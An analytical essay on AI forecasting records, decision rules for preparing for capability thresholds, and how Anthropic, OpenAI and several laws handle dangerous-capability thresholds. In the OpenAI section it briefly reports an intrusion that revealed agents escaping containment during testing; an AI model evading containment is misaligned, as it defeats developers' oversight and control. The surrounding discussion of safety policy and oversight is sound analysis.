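Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimate how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. If something takes 18 months instead of the scenario's 12, its pace is about 67%.

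| Subject | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI assistants that order food or manage a budget | Impressive but unreliable, and struggling for users | Broadly correct |

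Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They preferred to average the predictions by category, which made the scenario look worse. Averaging them individually gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in the forecast model's central trajectory, but at only 66% of the pace in the forecast's published graph, which contained an error. The 66% figure is the fairer score because readers saw the published graph.

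By August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. Part of the increase came from leaving out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. The update also counted the scenario's mid-2026 prediction about China as a clear miss, because the government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects.

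Being on pace early is weak evidence for a scenario whose curve gets steeper. The trajectory that closely matched METR's data in February leads to an 80% horizon of three working weeks by the end of 2026. The best measured value in February was 90 minutes, so the horizon would have had to double more than six times in ten months. At 4 to 9 hours, the horizon is still four or five doublings short. Naam makes a similar criticism using OpenAI's internal data.

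The effect of AI on AI research may be an exception. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and in August this was one of its predictions furthest behind schedule. METR's benchmark estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in November was also 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Infobae reports. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that reality is several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

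The two numbers are identical, but the match is weaker than it looks because METR's estimate covers every cause of faster improvement, while the scenario's covers only help from AI. METR's guess about AI's share implies a figure of about 1.7 times for AI alone, which would still be close to the scenario's forecast and well above Greenblatt's.

The project's current forecasts will be harder to score because they now describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. If a government or company slows development, a missed date won't count against the forecasts. This condition makes sense for planning, but it gives the forecasters an excuse that the original scenario didn't have.

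Some other public forecasting records don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That 48% hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade.

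### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. She was somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. On 14 January, Cotra (2026) published new medians and ranges for the end of 2026. The ranges below run from her 20th to 80th percentile.

| Quantity | Median | Range | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About a working week |
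| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | Not given | 167 in September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | About $135 billion without xAI |

Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR, wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

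Cotra's second reason was that few jobs are a single month-long problem in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour problem. A team can usually divide a month's work into pieces. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and split up a project of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

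So far her original forecast looks better than her revision. If the horizon is now about 40 hours, her January median was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, and her revised figure of 100 hours is too high by about one and a third doublings. She revised her forecast largely because of the estimate for Opus 4.6, which she knew was noisy. The November figure is uncertain too, and a stronger model could still appear before the deadline.

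Cotra also listed five things AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and expected to be right about four. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's disproof of a central geometry conjecture suggests this may be the one she got wrong.

### Does a capability index predict revenue?

Even an accurate forecast of capability is of limited use to an investor unless capability predicts something the investor cares about. The AI Futures Project has tried to link revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To combine about 40 benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α, then chooses the values that best fit

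$$\text{benchmark score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

The index can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and a benchmark on which every model scores near the top has little effect on the ranking. Its units are arbitrary, but Cotra estimates that a score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about 17% per point. But the index has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so this is almost the same as saying that revenue grows tenfold a year. Any other measure that rose steadily over the period would fit the revenue data about as well. The data also cover only a few companies and a few years.

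The relationship between capability scores and revenue looks less stable for individual companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the top score at 142.3 in December 2024, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts it at 167. Over that time, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $5.5 billion to nearly $70 billion, a tenfold increase for every 22 points. Anthropic's rose from about $0.9 billion to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The AI Futures Project took 161 as the top score at around that time, which implies a tenfold increase for every 10 points. Anthropic presumably won some business that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, and no one could have predicted that from an index of general capability.

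A better test is whether revenue growth speeds up when the index does. The leading companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic grew in the first half of 2026 at a pace that would multiply their revenue by 8 in a year, and in the latest three months at a pace that would multiply it by 17. The index showed no comparable acceleration. Wiblin attributes the faster growth to AI agents becoming reliable enough at each step of a programming task, around December 2025, that delegating the task was quicker than doing it. This capability threshold for one kind of work seems to explain the timing better than the general index does. However, nobody in these records had named the threshold in advance and predicted what would follow.

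The AI Futures Project is cautious about its rule because revenue also depends on how much computing power companies devote to customers and on their margins. It expects revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year from now on, which at the index's recent pace means tenfold per 18 to 21 points. The project uses the rule as one of three ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same date. But he chose the inputs by judgement, and the project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

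### Adoption, jobs and security incidents

Revenue is the only economic effect with a clear numerical score in these records, and forecasters underestimated it. In the AI Digest survey, the median prediction for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Applying the same growth to a better estimate of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still more than a quarter too low.

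The same forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But they seem to have underestimated how much people would pay for AI, so it isn't true that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate every real-world effect.

None of these records includes a scored forecast of how many firms would adopt AI or how many jobs it would affect. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has predicted that workers with up to a year's experience will remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, but the first of these predictions resolves at the end of 2026. The institute's 2022 tournament included a question about labour force participation that resolves in 2030. The scored security questions concern OpenAI's ratings of its own models, which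 can rise without any attack. The 2026 version of the AI Digest survey, which the AI Futures Project announced in January, covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on research speed.

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Most questions that resolve quickly are about popular benchmarks, which are easy to score and which AI companies try hard to improve on. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked about consequences instead, but only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part.

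Good short-term forecasters disagree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. An employer can reasonably trust a good benchmark forecaster about next year's programming tools, but the forecaster's record is very weak evidence of whether they are right about mass unemployment in 2040.

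## Using capability thresholds in decisions

A planner can often act on a forecast that isn't very accurate, because they only need to know whether an event is likely enough to make preparing worthwhile. The required probability can be so low that people with very different forecasts should all prepare.

Suppose preparing for an AI capability costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a system crossed the threshold. If *p* is the chance that a system crosses it within the time that preparation takes, preparing now pays when

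$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

For example, a hospital group might want to replace its oldest networked equipment before AI systems can break into it. If the work costs $1 million, takes 18 months and would prevent a $20 million loss, the group should start once the chance that AI systems reach that threshold within 18 months is above 5%. Later dates don't affect the decision yet, because if the threshold turns out to be four years away, the group can start in two years and still finish on time.

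Forecasters usually publish median dates, which the group would have to convert into the chance of a crossing within 18 months. If the chance is the same every year, a median four years away implies a 23% chance within 18 months. Even a median 20 years away implies just over 5%, so the group should start under either forecast. But a constant chance is a poor assumption for a capability that clearly needs several more years of progress, so it's better to ask forecasters directly about the next 18 months.

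### False alarms and partial protection

The rule needs two adjustments. Preparation may prevent only a share *q* of the loss, and a false alarm may have an extra cost *F*, for example because staff ignore the next warning. Preparing then pays when

$$p > \frac{C+F}{qL+F}$$

| Share of the loss prevented | Extra cost of a false alarm | Start above |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 5% |
| Half | None | 10% |
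| All | $2 million | 14% |
| Half | $2 million | 25% |
| All | −$0.5 million (the new equipment is useful anyway) | 3% |

The group may be only partly protected if the threshold is crossed before the work is finished. If every month of work adds the same protection, and a crossing is equally likely at any time in the 18 months, the group will on average be half protected when it happens. If nothing works until the whole programme is finished, starting now can't help with a crossing in month ten. The group should then consider the chance of a crossing soon after month 18, when a programme started today would be ready but one started later would not.

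A warning can be worth acting on even if it's usually wrong. Suppose the group puts the chance of a crossing at 4% and waits for more evidence. A test gives a warning 80% of the time when a crossing is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. After a warning, the chance rises to 25%, and without one it falls below 1%. Three in four warnings will be false, but 25% is far above the basic 5% threshold.

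The rule is least useful for enormous losses. If the loss were $20 billion, a $1 million programme would break even at a probability of 0.005%, which no forecaster can reliably tell from zero. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and that precautions use up resources that could solve present problems. If the hospital group could save $3 million by spending the same $1 million on something else, the true cost of preparing is $3 million and the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. The losses from regulation are even harder to estimate because nobody can list the inventions that a rule discouraged.

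### Matching decisions to stages

Sarma and colleagues connect each kind of decision to one of their three stages: capability, deployment and effects on society. Security agencies should respond when a developer demonstrates a dangerous capability and plan for the shorter plausible timelines. Labour ministries can respond to observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, because research programmes and training take years and are expensive to stop and restart.

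This division makes sense because a security agency may get no second chance, while a labour ministry can usually adjust a policy as evidence arrives. But security agencies can respond to a capability before release only if they know about it. In August 2026, a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An agency that relies on voluntary disclosure may not hear from a less cooperative company.

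Waiting for observed effects has problems too. Economists can see that employment has lagged among young workers in exposed jobs and still disagree about whether AI is the cause, so a ministry that waited for them to agree could be delayed for years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI might displace workers too quickly for ordinary retraining to help, and that new unemployment insurance or retraining schemes take years of legislation. A ministry could therefore use the preparation rule to decide when to build such a scheme, and wait for observed effects before paying out much money.

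### Exercises on the day after AGI

In a series of exercises in 2024, RAND tested how officials might respond to an AGI claim. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. Participants advised the US president, and someone played the national security adviser. They first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

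The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

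Nobody assigned the definitions at random, so they may not have caused the differences in advice. Someone who already favoured an aggressive policy might have chosen a definition that made AGI sound decisive. Still, the participants had the same briefing and couldn't agree on what it meant. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a company's claim was true and whether the advantage would last. A briefing that described what the system could do, how reliably and at what cost would have helped them more than the word "AGI".

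### Trip wires and reassessment triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments against "trip wires", which are advance commitments to respond automatically in a particular way when AI crosses a threshold. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when a system reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

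The history is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no government had promised to act when an AI passed the bar exam. The objection about unforeseen circumstances is stronger, since a rule written in 2023 to stop the release of any model that could find serious software flaws might have kept a useful tool from defenders.

Sarma and colleagues prefer reassessment triggers, which are observable events after which a decision maker must review a plan, with no response fixed in advance. They give two examples that should make planners question long timelines. One is an AI system that can complete several-week software projects by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 arguably did this when it rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, although it had the original program to check its work against. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than half of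 AI research. The nearest public figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, well short of half.

An agency that had adopted the first trigger should therefore already be reviewing its plans, at least to decide whether easily checked software counts. To make sure the review happens, the agency could name the organisation that measures the indicator, set a deadline for the meeting and require a written explanation if nothing changes. But officials can still hold the review, write the explanation and change nothing.

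### The case for binding commitments

A binding commitment makes it harder to do nothing, because a company or government decides what it will do before it faces the pressure of a valuable product or a rival's progress. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't.

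The policy partly worked. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The company put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. It's hard to know what Anthropic would have done without the policy, but a deadline tied to the next model could plausibly push a busy company to finish security work.

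A commitment that would hurt a company's business can also backfire. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means months without a new product, the company has a reason not to declare it. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company would have plenty of opportunity to avoid doing so, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Slower studies ended after more powerful models had come out.

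### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer promised to pause. The old promise, which Semafor describes as a "binary trigger", was never quite unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people hadn't noticed the footnote, and Anthropic hadn't corrected the impression that its pledge was binding.

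Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Under the preparation rule, a pause by one company gives only partial protection. If five companies are equally likely to cause a disaster and one of them stops, the pause prevents at most a fifth of the expected loss. With the costs in the hospital example, the threshold for acting would rise from 5% to 25%. A pause could do more good if it persuaded governments or other companies that the danger was real. Williams and Freund also make this point, but their main concern about losing the pledge was that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

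Models were nearing the old thresholds, which probably contributed to the change, although no incident prompted it. Anthropic also cited uncertainty about when a model had crossed a threshold, the lack of political support for regulation, and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone. On 10 February, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the next threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the new policy left that threshold out. Anthropic changed the rule when it was close to having consequences, but the timing doesn't show that the company was avoiding a particular result, because a complete rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks.

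The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. The company can also choose to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

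A model counts as highly capable in AI research if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This threshold is no easier to judge than the old ones. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled uses a later baseline and includes causes other than AI, so two people could accept the estimate and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

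Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep an empty promise. Admitting it does seem more honest. But they also note that a company that blames competition should campaign harder for rules that bind its competitors, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

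### What made OpenAI slow down

A threshold clearly drove OpenAI's first decision about Astra. Once the company couldn't rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing development of one of its models because of cyber risks. The Hugging Face intrusion can't have been the direct reason for the slowdown, since Astra wasn't involved.

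The rule applied even though OpenAI was uncertain whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which avoided a long argument about it. The threshold led to stronger security and restricted access, but only a short delay. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI gave both the intrusion and Astra's possible Critical status as reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training, so outsiders can't fully separate the two. The intrusion seems the better explanation for the wider pause, because it revealed a failure to contain agents during testing that could affect many models, while the Critical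 rule applied only to Astra.

Competition didn't cause either delay. It may have kept them short, but OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August, though it at least followed its existing rule first. Both developers therefore revised their rules as their models approached the most demanding levels.

These cases suggest that automatic responses work best when they're temporary and affordable. A company can promise to restrict a model for a few weeks whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, because a false alarm won't ruin the company. A promise to stop for years is much less believable if rivals can continue. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary pauses by companies can't end competition between states.

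### What laws measure instead of AGI

A law can bind competitors within one jurisdiction at the same time. But officials need a test they can apply without first agreeing on what AGI is. The European Union, California and New York all use the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations. The two states also use the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue |
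|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No test |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million |

The European computation threshold works rather like a reassessment trigger. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has similar capabilities.

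A developer can estimate training computation before the model exists, so officials get a warning before anyone can test the finished model. Training computation also tends to rise with capability. But Sarma and colleagues call thresholds based on such inputs crude, because the same input can produce different capabilities, developers can adjust their training to stay below the threshold, and outsiders often can't check the figures.

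A fixed computation threshold also becomes less suitable as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, another developer could reproduce it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations after about two years, and neither American law would apply. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as a newer estimate suggests, this would take only one year. Training computation also doesn't account for what people do with the model afterwards. For example, a different harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any further training.

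Revenue is easier to audit, and a revenue test spares small companies from paperwork they can't afford. Revenue also gives some indication of how many people a faulty product could affect. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a developer with few customers can still publish the parameters of a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. New York's legislature originally chose a threshold of more than $100 million spent on computing. That would have covered a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which a revenue test misses.

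These numbers mainly determine which developers must explain how they manage severe risks. The developers define the dangerous capabilities themselves, in frameworks much like those Anthropic and OpenAI wrote voluntarily. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and to publish their reasons for any significant change within 30 days of making it. A company could still drop a promise to pause, but it would have to explain why. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must also consider every year whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer need updating.
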